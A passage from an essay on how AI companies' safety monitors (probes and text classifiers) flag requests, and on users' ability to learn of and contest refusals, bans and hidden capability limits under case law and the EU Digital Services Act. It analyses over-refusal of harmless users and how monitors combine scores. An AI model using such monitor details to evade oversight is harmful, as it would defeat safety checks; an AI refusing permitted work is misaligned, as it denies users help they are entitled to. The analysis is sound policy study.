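On average, it can be sensible to trust the probe when its score is very high or very low. But this means no second monitor reads harmless requests whose phrasing or subject drives the score very high. If the teacher's question scored just above the lower threshold, Flash might recognise it as lesson planning, but with a score near the top, the system would classify it as an attack without a second check. This design is experimental, and although its findings informed Google's live probes, those may divide the work differently.

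Anthropic's design for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lies between these two. In the shadow deployment, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and the system ended up flagging 0.05%. So for every 110 exchanges that the probe found suspicious, the full system would have blocked about one. Unlike OpenAI's separate check, the text classifier does not have the last word. The system takes the two monitors' scores before the sigmoid and computes

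final = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × text classifier

Suppose, for simplicity, that the system blocks a request when the combined score is above zero. A probe score of +4 and a text score of −4 indicate equal confidence in opposite directions, but they combine to 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4, so the system blocks the request. To prevent that, the text score would have to be about 1.2 times as far below zero as the probe score is above it. The system could therefore block the teacher's question because of a probe score that nobody can interpret, even if the text classifier rates the question harmless.

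Cunningham and colleagues have evidence for keeping the probe's score in the final decision. Combining the two monitors stopped more attacks in their tests than using either alone. In 198,000 attempts to break the finished system, testers found one serious vulnerability, the lowest rate of any system in the study. But adding the probe may have led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests. The version with the probe refused 0.050% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for an earlier cascade made only of text classifiers.

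Of the three designs, OpenAI's best protects a flagged person from the probe's errors, if the separate check is good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same pause and check for the model it released in September, but the system around them became stricter. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, found that the safeguarded Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%.

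Refusals of harmful requests were more common with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but refusals of harmless requests were almost five times as common, so each refusal is weaker evidence about the person who receives it. In this test, a refusal multiplied the odds that a request was harmful by 66.2 / 1, or about 66, with GPT-5.6 Sol, and by 82.9 / 4.7, or about 18, with Astra. The results include cases where the model itself declined, so the classifiers don't account for the whole change.

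In a later test, described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant of the next model with its biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused the requests even without the classifiers. Until then, the classifiers had apparently compensated for a gap in the model's own training.

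### What a drug dog's alert is for

American courts have dealt for decades with a comparable signal, the alert of a drug-detection dog. The dog cannot say what it smelled, and its handler sees only that it has alerted. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered when such an alert gives police probable cause to search.

A sheriff's deputy stopped Clayton Harris's truck over an expired number plate. When Harris refused a search, the deputy led his dog, Aldo, around the truck, and Aldo alerted at the driver's door. The deputy searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, but none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect. While Harris was out on bail, the same deputy stopped him again. Aldo alerted again, but this time the deputy searched the truck and found nothing of interest.

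Florida's highest court held that prosecutors had to produce a drug-sniffing dog's field record, including how often it had alerted when there were no drugs. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the court that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog after testing it under controlled conditions, a judge may presume that its alert gives probable cause for a search. The defendant can contest this by questioning the handler or by presenting evidence that the training or testing was poor.

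The alert entitled the deputy to search Harris's truck, but the prosecution relied on what the search found. An unexplained signal is much easier to accept when it only starts an inquiry, because the inquiry can produce evidence that people can examine and dispute. OpenAI's pause uses the probe in roughly this way, whereas a system that blocks on an extreme score decides on the signal alone.

The comparison supports a second check for another reason. Searching a truck delays the driver and intrudes on their privacy, so the law requires some justification first. A second monitor reads text that the company's model is already processing, and uses mainly computing time. A flag with 3.5% precision is ample reason to run another program, though it would be a poor basis for searching someone's home.

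The court's trust in controlled tests applies less well to monitors. Kagan discounted field records partly because an officer who finds nothing cannot tell a mistaken dog from one that smelled drugs no longer in the car. But controlled tests of a monitor measure only its recall and false positive rate. Its precision also depends on how rare harm is in real traffic, so a company has to examine real flags to measure it. Where its privacy rules allow, the company can have people read a sample of the flagged exchanges and count how many were harmless, which would produce something close to the field record Florida's judges wanted.

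### From a pause to the police

The strength of evidence a company needs should also depend on how easily it can undo what it does next. The usual responses run from a delay of seconds to a call to the police:

| Action | What a harmless user loses | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A few seconds | The answer resumes once a check clears it |
| Fallback | Some quality in the answer | The user returns to the stronger model for the next question |
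| Refusal | The answer | The user rewords the request or looks elsewhere |
| Account restriction | Some abilities, in later conversations too | The company lifts it or approves the user for special access |
| Ban | The account and any work that depends on it | Only the company can restore it |
| Referral to police | Privacy, and possibly liberty | The company cannot take it back |

The order can change with the circumstances, because a pause that is trivial for somebody reading an answer on a screen can ruin a job that an AI agent is running overnight. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A separate monitor looks for misconduct by Astra itself. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action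 and continue. For developers who use the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

A fallback is mild as long as the user knows about it, but the original plan for one of Fable 5's restrictions did not include telling users. OpenAI makes a similar fallback optional. ChatGPT and Codex users blocked by GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards can choose to retry on a less capable model. Those safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models.

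Acting on a person is a larger step than acting on a request. OpenAI says an account that reaches certain risk thresholds may go to a deeper automated review and "in certain cases, manual review". The company may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, cut off its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity abilities, or suspend or ban it. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds or promise that a person will review the case before each step. It acknowledges that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and may catch valuable defensive work.

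Repeated flags seem like much better evidence than a single one. If errors were independent, each new flag would multiply the odds of harm by another 1,800, and two would make harm far more likely than not. But even independent errors add up over a year. Among the busiest users, those who send 2,000 harmless requests in a year, about 8% would get three or more false flags. A company that treated three flags a year as a pattern would wrongly suspect them.

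Errors cluster by subject, so the real distribution is probably more lopsided, with most people getting no flags and a few specialists getting many. OpenAI looks for repeated attempts to get prohibited help, but a toxicology lecturer preparing a term of classes could produce a similar record. The tenth flag on the same harmless subject adds almost no evidence to the first, because the same mistake caused both.

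For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests, including most dual-use requests it would normally allow, and has its monitors take in more context. If false flags count towards that assessment, one mistake makes further refusals more likely.

OpenAI's main remedy is to verify who people are. It may invite a flagged user to apply for trusted access, which gives vetted users more dual-use help. Vetting lowers the prior odds of harm in the base-rate calculation, so the same flag is weaker evidence of harm. This is probably the most useful correction for professionals whose ordinary work looks suspicious. It does little for the teacher, because OpenAI's biology programme is for life-science organisations.

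Referral to the police is the hardest step to get right, because a mistake in either direction can be terrible. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over messages describing gun violence. Employees discussed whether to alert the police. The company banned the account but did not refer it, because it concluded that the messages did not meet its standard of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack and has since broadened its criteria for referral.

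The case is no evidence against probes, because OpenAI had not yet introduced its activation classifiers and people made the final decision. It is a strong argument for referring more accounts, because eight people died after a warning was missed. But a company that referred every flag at a precision of 3.5% would report about 28 harmless people for each dangerous one, and the police would have to work out which was which. OpenAI's employees could at least argue about what the user had written. With only a score, they would have had no basis for that argument, and little to tell the police if they had called.

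## What the user is told and how a decision can be contested

To dispute a flag, a person has to know that it happened and know enough about it to say something relevant. A company can disclose anything from nothing at all to a full explanation. For the teacher whose question about nerve toxins crossed the threshold, the levels would look like this:

| Level of disclosure | What the teacher learns | What the company has to know |
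|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She gets an answer, perhaps a worse one | Nothing |
| That the system intervened | "A safety check stopped this answer" | That it acted |
| Which policy area | "The check concerned biology" | Which classifier fired |
| Which passage triggered it | "The trigger was in your attachment" | What lowers the score when removed |
| Why the score was high | "You asked for a restricted method" | What the probe responds to |

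An opaque score rules out only the last level of disclosure. A company can tell users that a score crossed a threshold without understanding the score, so if it tells them nothing, it does so by choice.

A company can easily name the policy area if it trains a separate classifier for each one, but a single probe trained on every kind of harm at once could not supply a category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, lists five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other prohibited uses. A refusal usually includes a short explanation, but the one in the guide's example only repeats the category, saying that the request "could enable cyber harm". Refusals that fit no named category come with neither a category nor an explanation.

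This information goes to the developer, who may not pass it on. If the teacher were using a lesson-planning app built on Claude, the app's maker would receive the word "bio" and decide what to show her. Developers can also have Anthropic switch models automatically after a refusal. For about an hour after that, the system may send the rest of the conversation directly to the second model. Those later answers lack the usual marker of a switch because no new refusal has occurred, so the developer has to check other fields to notice that the second model is answering.

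Finding the passage that triggered the flag is harder. The token at which the score crosses the threshold is an unreliable guide, and it is better to remove a passage and compute the score again. If the teacher's question passes without the textbook chapter she attached, the company can truthfully tell her that, regardless of what the probe responds to. The refusals in Anthropic's guide have no field for this information.

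### Fable 5's hidden restriction

Anthropic originally planned to tell some users of Claude Fable 5 nothing. It released the model on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. One passage covered requests for help developing the most advanced language models, such as designing the chips or computing systems used to train them. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and the company said it was also concerned about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards.

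The passage is no longer in the card, but the software developer Simon Willison quoted part of it the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). According to the quoted text, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but the system would make it less effective. The system might alter the prompt, adjust the model's activations to steer its behaviour, or apply a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

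Protests began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that by the afternoon of 10 June the company had decided to make the restriction visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". In a longer statement, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic promised that flagged requests would always switch openly to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Developers whose software reaches the model through the API would get a reason for each refusal.

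The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision under 11 June. It says that an earlier version described the initial safeguards and lists the sections that changed, but doesn't reproduce the old wording. The main remaining description of the original design is in a section on the model's welfare, which says that the safeguards involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. The section reports only that the version that went live didn't increase signs of distress in the model, which is little evidence of how much worse the answers were.

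Anthropic had a serious argument for hiding the restriction. Testers can more easily work out which requests get through a visible safeguard, so the company has to give it a wider safety margin than a hidden one. By Anthropic's account, hiding the restriction would have let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. When it reversed course, it warned that users would see more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

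The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), accepts this account of the trade-off but objects that Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% covers only requests the system would have altered, and leaves out everyone who would worry that theirs had been. Thezvi argues that if 3% of queries came from users with that worry, the damage would exceed that of openly downgrading 0.3% of requests. These figures are illustrative, but the point holds. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's answers are poor for ordinary reasons and another 0.03% are poor because of the hidden safeguard. A user who gets a poor answer then has less than a 1% chance that the safeguard caused it, but cannot rule it out. For people who train language models, the chance would be much higher.

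Hiding the restriction would also have made its errors harder to find, because Anthropic relies partly on user reports to correct its classifiers, and users can't report an intervention they don't know about. The company might have correctly measured few false positives, but if its measurement was wrong, the affected users could not have pointed out the error.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, told his followers that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Notifying users doesn't resolve either objection, because the restriction still exists. Willison welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop this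 category of refusals entirely.

In Anthropic's defence, thezvi points out that every AI company already uses training to suppress some outputs in ways users cannot see. But training changes the model for everyone, and outsiders can test and compare the result. The hidden safeguard would have given selected users a worse product under the same name. That is hard to justify when Anthropic could have visibly switched them to Opus 4.8, which would still have given them a good answer.

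### What secrecy protects

The same concern applies, less strongly, to other kinds of disclosure, because the more precisely a company explains what triggered a monitor, the more it helps people evade it. The word "biology" reveals almost nothing, so there is little reason to withhold it. Naming the passage reveals more, and publishing the detailed rules reveals even more.

Similarly, American law requires banks to report transactions they suspect involve crime to a unit of the US Treasury and forbids them to tell the customer. A warning could prompt a money launderer to move the funds or destroy evidence. If the bank later closes the account, an innocent customer may never learn whether a report contributed to the decision.

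In the report, though, the bank has to describe what happened and why it looked suspicious, and investigators outside the bank can check this description against the records. The reason is secret only from the customer. A probe's score comes with no such description for an investigator to check. Filing a report also takes no money from the customer, whereas a monitor that refuses a request denies the user help immediately.

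The US no-fly list is a closer comparison, because people on it lose something immediately and the government has reasons to keep its evidence secret. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), thirteen American citizens and permanent residents challenged the list after airlines had refused to let them board. When they had complained through the government's procedure, the government had neither confirmed nor denied that they were listed. Anna Brown, a federal district judge in Oregon, held that this violated due process. She ordered the government to create a procedure that told them whether they were on the list and gave them enough of the reasons to respond. She suggested substitutes for disclosing classified material to them, such as giving them an unclassified summary or disclosing the material to a lawyer with a security clearance.

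The government then changed the procedure so that it would tell eligible Americans whether they were on the list and, where it thought this possible, give them an unclassified summary of the reasons. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the new procedure as applied to the four remaining plaintiffs, even though the government had withheld some of its reasons and evidence and had not given them the live hearing they wanted. The court recognised how much they had lost but gave great weight to national security.

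These decisions bind the government, so a chatbot company can use them only as a guide. They are hard to apply even then, because both of Brown's substitutes assume that someone knows the reason for the decision and could disclose it. An official can summarize a classified file, but nobody can summarize a score of 0.73, and a lawyer with every clearance would see only a list of activations.

The nearest equivalent would be for a person to read the teacher's conversation and decide whether it breaks the company's rules. If it does, the reviewer can tell her which rule and why, so she has a stated reason to contest, even if that reason isn't what raised the score. If the reviewer finds no violation, the company can lift the block. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Kashem*, the teacher can read most of the evidence, because it is her own message.

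### Remedies that need no reason

The quickest remedy is to rephrase the request, which takes a minute and involves no one else. OpenAI has used a notice that says a chat "was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk", suggests rephrasing if this seems wrong, and invites people who do security work to apply for special access. But attackers rephrase too, so a company that makes this easier for the teacher also makes it easier for them. Honest users may also start choosing their words to avoid being flagged. thezvi quotes two users, possibly joking, who were choosing their technical vocabulary to suit Fable 5.

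Anthropic charges for some refused requests, even when the model has produced no answer, to discourage repeated attempts. It does this in categories, such as biology, where it measures few false positives as of September 2026. If the teacher's app used the API, its maker could pay for each of her refused attempts because of an error rate that only Anthropic can check.

Giving feedback also takes little effort. After the June reversal, Anthropic pointed users of its apps to a thumbs-down button and users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to a feedback command. API users could appeal flagged requests through a form. These reports may prevent similar mistakes for later users, but they don't guarantee that the person who files one will get a decision on their own case.

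Human review can correct an individual mistake if the company has kept the conversation. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it required customers to let it retain their data for 30 days. thezvi lists this among the reasons not to use the model, and a school might reasonably agree. But without a stored copy, a reviewer would have to rely on whatever the user could supply.

Procedures for whole accounts are more formal. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, a banned user can log in and complete a form asking the Safeguards team to investigate. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review, and users who receive a warning can dispute it by email. The page gives no deadline for a decision and says replies are taking longer than normal.

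### How often appeals succeed

Anthropic publishes its appeal figures every six months. Its *Platform Security* (2025) gives the figures for late 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the latest. No AI Lockout, a campaign against unexplained account closures, reproduces Anthropic's figures for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
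|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold between the last two periods, while successful appeals grew about 25-fold. Anthropic may have begun banning more people by mistake or become more willing to admit mistakes, but we can't tell which from the totals. The totals also include bans for opening an account from an unsupported country and for other breaches of the terms, which may have nothing to do with a monitor. Some appeals were probably still undecided at the end of June, so the success rate among decided cases may be above 11%.

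The figures also don't show how many bans were wrong. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If everyone with a good case appealed and the reviewers got every case right, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts. If those who appealed were typical of everyone banned, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably somewhere in between, because many wrongly banned people may not appeal, while spammers and fraudsters have less reason to. These estimates exclude refused requests, which users experience more often than bans, and the page gives no figures for them.

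EU law gives social media users a right to complain about moderation decisions to the platform and then to an outside body. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. In *DSA appeals*, the blogger Maynard calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, using reports from the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of those cases.

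The best figures on independent review come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre hears disputes about six social networks, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but not about chatbots. Users pay nothing, and its decisions don't bind the platforms. It made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, taking an average of 65 days for each. When its staff could see the disputed material, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

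That figure overstates how often people in the teacher's position won, since many of the cases came from users who wanted a platform to remove somebody else's post. Users whose own content had been removed won 52% of their reviewed cases, and users with suspended accounts won 35%. People who take a dispute this far tend to have better cases than average. Even so, the platform's first decision was evidently wrong quite often when an independent person read the material.

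In 7,378 decisions, 72% of the total, the platform did not supply the disputed content, so Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user by default. Suspensions were the worst affected. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but had reviewed the content in fewer than 150 by the end of March. Some platforms said they couldn't find the relevant post, and others sent the text of the user's profile instead. The centre says users who won by default write every week to complain that the process has failed them.

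An AI company that sent a reviewer only a score would cause much the same problem, because the reviewer would also need the conversation and the rule. Users would need to know whether the company had complied with the reviewer's decision. The centre says platforms still don't report this consistently.

### Proving who you are

Identity checks can resolve a dispute without explaining why the score was high, because they give the company new information about the user. They work best when the dispute is about identity. ChatGPT, for example, estimates whether a user is under 18 and further restricts sexual content and gore for those it judges to be minors. An adult misjudged as a minor can lift these restrictions by proving their age with a selfie or an identity document.

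A passport is much weaker evidence that a request for attack code is harmless, so OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has further requirements. Individual applicants must be at least 18, live in a supported region, and have an eligible paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key. They must then pass identity verification. OpenAI also considers their intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

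Approval for the first tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but leaves the standard safeguards in place on GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models. Users need the higher tier, Daybreak Red, to get fewer refusals on those models.

The checks can also go wrong in ways users cannot contest. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user says they had had access since April. Their work account couldn't meet the new security requirements, so OpenAI's support staff suggested opening a personal one. The user did so and passed the identity check, but the site still displayed a message that the identity "couldn't be verified" or that the account was ineligible. OpenAI acknowledges that it removed other people's access because of a separate technical error in verification, and it asked them to reapply with no guarantee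 of success. Support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Someone who applies because of an unexplained flag may therefore also be rejected without explanation.

Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for people whose defensive security work its Opus models block. It also runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it says gives life science professionals access to several models with safeguards "more permissive for biology-related work". The second program is plainly intended for applicants like a pharmacologist at a drug company and probably not for a schoolteacher, though the teacher may explain toxins to more people in a year.

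Schemes like these favour people with an employer, a recognised profession and the right documents. A self-taught programmer who finds security flaws in her spare time may do useful work but have trouble proving it. Some applicants will be unable to afford a subscription and a security key, and others will be excluded because they live in an unsupported region, whatever they can prove. A journalist or dissident may have good reason not to link a passport to a record of everything they ask.

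Companies can defend restricting these credentials, since credentials that anyone could obtain would be useless for controlling access. But the monitor still flags people who cannot get them, some of them often. A sixteen-year-old learning network security, for example, will ask many of the questions that probes wrongly flag, but cannot join Daybreak for another two years.

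## What content moderation law requires

Companies offer most of these remedies voluntarily and can withdraw them. A statute could make some of them rights, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) comes closest to doing so. It governs how online services in the European Union moderate what users write and upload, and it can entitle a user to notice, a reason and an appeal. But lawmakers wrote it with social networks and online marketplaces in mind, and much of it may not apply to a chatbot that refuses to answer a question.

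### Which services owe what

The duties in the *Digital Services Act* depend on the kind of service. Some apply to every "intermediary service", a broad class that runs from internet providers to search engines. More apply to hosting services, which store information that users provide, at the users' request. Online platforms, such as Facebook, have the most duties of the three. They are hosting services that also make this information available to the public.

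Article 14 applies to every intermediary service. Each company's terms must describe in plain language how it restricts what users provide, including any use of algorithms and human review. The company must also enforce its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. A company covered by this rule could not leave a whole category of blocking out of its terms, though Article 14 doesn't require it to notify each person it blocks.

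Article 15 requires regular public reports on moderation, with indicators of how accurate the company's automated tools are and how often they may err. The article doesn't specify how to calculate accuracy, and the choice of measure matters a great deal when harm is rare. The monitor in the earlier base-rate example missed two harmful exchanges out of a million and wrongly flagged about 500 harmless ones. Its company could truthfully report that the monitor was 99.95% accurate or that 96.5% of its flags were wrong. Only the second figure would help a flagged person judge the flag.

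Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give a user a statement of reasons when it hides or removes what the user provided, stops payments, suspends all or part of the service, or suspends the user's account. This applies when the service acts because it considers the user's material illegal or against its terms.

Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. A platform that handled a complaint by rerunning the same probe would break this rule. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe.

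### A statement of reasons for the teacher

Suppose the biology teacher lives in the EU and Article 17 covers her chatbot. The company has to send her a statement, and the probe's score is all it has to go on:

| What Article 17 requires | What the company could write | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction, with its duration where relevant | "We stopped the answer to your question about toxins. You can keep using the service." | Nothing |
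| The facts and circumstances relied on | "An automated check scored your question above our limit for biological risk." | What in the question raised the score |
| Any use of automated means | "Software detected your question and made the decision. No person read it." | Nothing |
| The term she broke, and why | "Our terms prohibit help with biological weapons. Your question broke this term because …" | The rest of the sentence |
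| How to seek redress | "You can complain here or go to court." | Nothing |

Article 17 requires a company to explain why the flagged question breaks its terms, not why the score was high. The company can therefore use a score it cannot explain and still comply, provided that a person, or perhaps a second model, reads the text and finds a reason in it. If the company acts on the score alone, it has no such reason to report.

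The company might point to the fourth paragraph of Article 17, which requires the statement to be only as precise and specific as is reasonably possible in the circumstances. That is a fair defence of the gap in the second row if nobody can explain the score, but a poor one for the gap in the fourth, because reading her question takes a minute. The same paragraph also requires the information to let the user make effective use of the available remedies.

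The company also could not refuse to give an explanation on the grounds that it would help attackers. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, accepts this concern in theory and acknowledges that explanations can be very costly to write. But Article 17 has exceptions only for deceptive commercial content and law enforcement, and it has no general proportionality test.

### Whether a chatbot is covered

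On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which placed it under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. The category covers search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to receive such a designation (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's press release, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The duties include assessing the risks its service poses to fundamental rights.

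Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web. OpenAI did not contest this description, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026). Other chatbots may fall into other categories. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source says the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok.

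Designation as a search engine doesn't by itself entitle the teacher to a reason or an appeal, because the duty to give reasons applies to hosting services and the complaint procedures apply to online platforms. A search engine must follow Articles 14 and 15, and a very large one must also submit to independent audits and report on its moderation twice a year.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers beyond web search, which ChatGPT doesn't use for every answer. Vermeulen and Lemoine say there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of search. If the chat function is treated that way, OpenAI might have to consider how often its monitors wrongly refuse people, though it still wouldn't have to explain any particular refusal.

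She would have a claim to reasons if ChatGPT were also a hosting service. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that it is. Users provide their prompts and implicitly ask the company to store them, because they return to old conversations and expect the chatbot to remember what they said. The argument is easier to make for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users build and can share, since these users deliberately upload instructions and files for the company to keep.

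Hacker and colleagues, whom Lorente and Gardhouse cite, take the opposite view. They argue that users request information from a generative model but hardly provide it, because the model writes the text. They also point to an EU court ruling that a host can lose its status by giving up its neutral position, for example by promoting what users post. A chatbot goes further by writing the content itself. Lorente and Gardhouse concede the point about the model's answers, but reply that users still provide prompts and custom GPTs.

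That reply seems right, and it would cover any chatbot that saves conversations, whether or not the Commission has designated it. But it gives the teacher only limited help, because the refusal she received must still be a "restriction" under Article 17. Her question is still on the screen, and the company withheld only its own answer, not anything she provided. She could argue that the company suspended the service "in part", but this stretches the phrase if she can ask another question a second later. Suspending her account over what she had typed would fit the article much better, since its list of restrictions names account suspensions separately.

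A second difficulty is that Article 17 applies only when the company considers the user's material illegal or contrary to its terms. If the company blocked the teacher's question as part of its safety margin, it could tell her that it never accused her of breaking a rule and so owes her no statement. A person blocked as a precaution would then get no explanation, even though a suspected rule-breaker would. A court could avoid this odd result by treating the restriction on toxicology as one of the company's terms.

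Even if the teacher won both arguments, she would have no right to complain under Article 20. That right applies only to online platforms, and Lorente and Gardhouse accept that private prompts don't meet this test, because the service doesn't disseminate them to the public. They think public custom GPTs do meet it. The maker of a popular quiz about toxins could then challenge its removal through the full procedure, even if the quiz asked the same questions the teacher had asked in private.

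### Mekić v. X

The Act clearly applies to social networks, and a Dutch case shows what a court expects when a network restricts a user automatically. Danny Mekić is a legal academic and privacy activist with more than 20,000 followers on X, formerly Twitter. On 11 October 2023 he posted a link to a news article about an EU plan to scan private messages for images of child abuse, which critics called disproportionate. His post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's automated detection system flagged the post and restricted his account.

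X stopped suggesting his name when people typed it, left his posts out of search results and hid them from the timelines of users who didn't follow him, all without telling him. He found out two days later, when other users said they couldn't find him. He wrote to X several times, and on 16 October X reviewed the post, found the restriction unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him.

Mekić brought two cases without a lawyer. In the first, he argued that X had broken its contract with him and breached the Digital Services Act. X replied that it had sent him three messages, which between them gave the required reasons. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) disagreed about each of them:

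- The message of 15 October 2023 was a standard reply saying that a specialist would review his request and might respond "in select cases". It didn't say that X had restricted him, why, or what he could do about it.
- The message of 14 November said that X had automated systems for detecting posts associated with child sexual exploitation, which could lead to temporary restrictions. X couldn't prove that he had received it, and the court found it far too general in any case.
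- The letter of 12 January 2024, from X's lawyer, identified the post and said that it broke no rules. It still left out the extent of the restriction and the ways to seek redress.

X also argued that it had too many posts to reasonably send everyone a proper statement. The court answered that the Act requires more effort from large platforms, and found that X had breached Article 17. But it refused to formally declare that X had acted unlawfully or to order X to write a new statement, because Mekić by then knew why X had restricted him and had not claimed that the breach harmed him.

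He did better on his contract claim. X's terms allowed it to withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason, which the court found unfair to consumers. Preventing the spread of child abuse images would have justified a restriction, but his post contained none, and the detection system's mistake did not excuse the restriction. The court awarded him the $1.87 he had claimed in subscription fees. It also ordered X to give him an effective point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay.

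The ruling sets a fairly low standard for what counts as a reason. By the time the court said that Mekić knew why X had restricted him, he knew which post had triggered the system and what the system was meant to detect. The judge did not ask how the software had mistaken a criticism of surveillance for child abuse. A company using a probe could meet this standard by identifying the message, the policy area, the restriction and the available remedies, without explaining the probe's score. But this was a small-claims case about a mistake X had already admitted. A court might ask for more if the company still insisted that the user had broken a rule.

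The Amsterdam District Court (2024) set a higher standard in Mekić's second case, which relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR gives people rights to their personal data and to information about certain automated decisions. X argued that the restriction wasn't an automated decision, because people had set the system's parameters. The court replied that nobody had taken part in the decision to restrict his account. The restriction also affected Mekić significantly, since he used the account professionally, and a suspected link to child abuse could have led to a report to an American organisation and even trouble entering the United States.

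X should therefore have told him about the restriction when it imposed it. The court also ordered X to give him enough information to understand the reasons for the decision and contest it, such as the factors the system had used. He was not entitled to the algorithm itself. X faced a penalty of €4,000 for every day it failed to comply.

This order would be much harder to comply with if the flag came from a probe. X's system selected posts by particular words, so X could name the word, and Mekić could reply that he had used it to discuss a law. A company using a probe could still name factors by listing the activations that most affected the teacher's score, but she couldn't respond to them.

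X then released internal notes about his account with large parts blacked out, and said that the rest would reveal trade secrets. On 14 April 2026, after about two and a half years of litigation over a five-day restriction, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely rejected this argument. The judges read the full notes and considered the redactions section by section, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X could withhold the names of employees and the exact times of automated actions, because the speed of its systems might be useful to people who run bots. For most of the rest, X had claimed a general risk without showing a concrete one. Before the ruling, Mekić had received only about 10% of the data X held on him, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

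Data protection law has also produced larger awards. Leerssen notes that a Belgian court ordered Meta to pay the politician Tom Vandendriessche €27,279 for restricting the visibility of his posts without telling him. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, Meta had not disclosed that it was making automated decisions, the logic behind them or their likely consequences.

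### Reasons by the million

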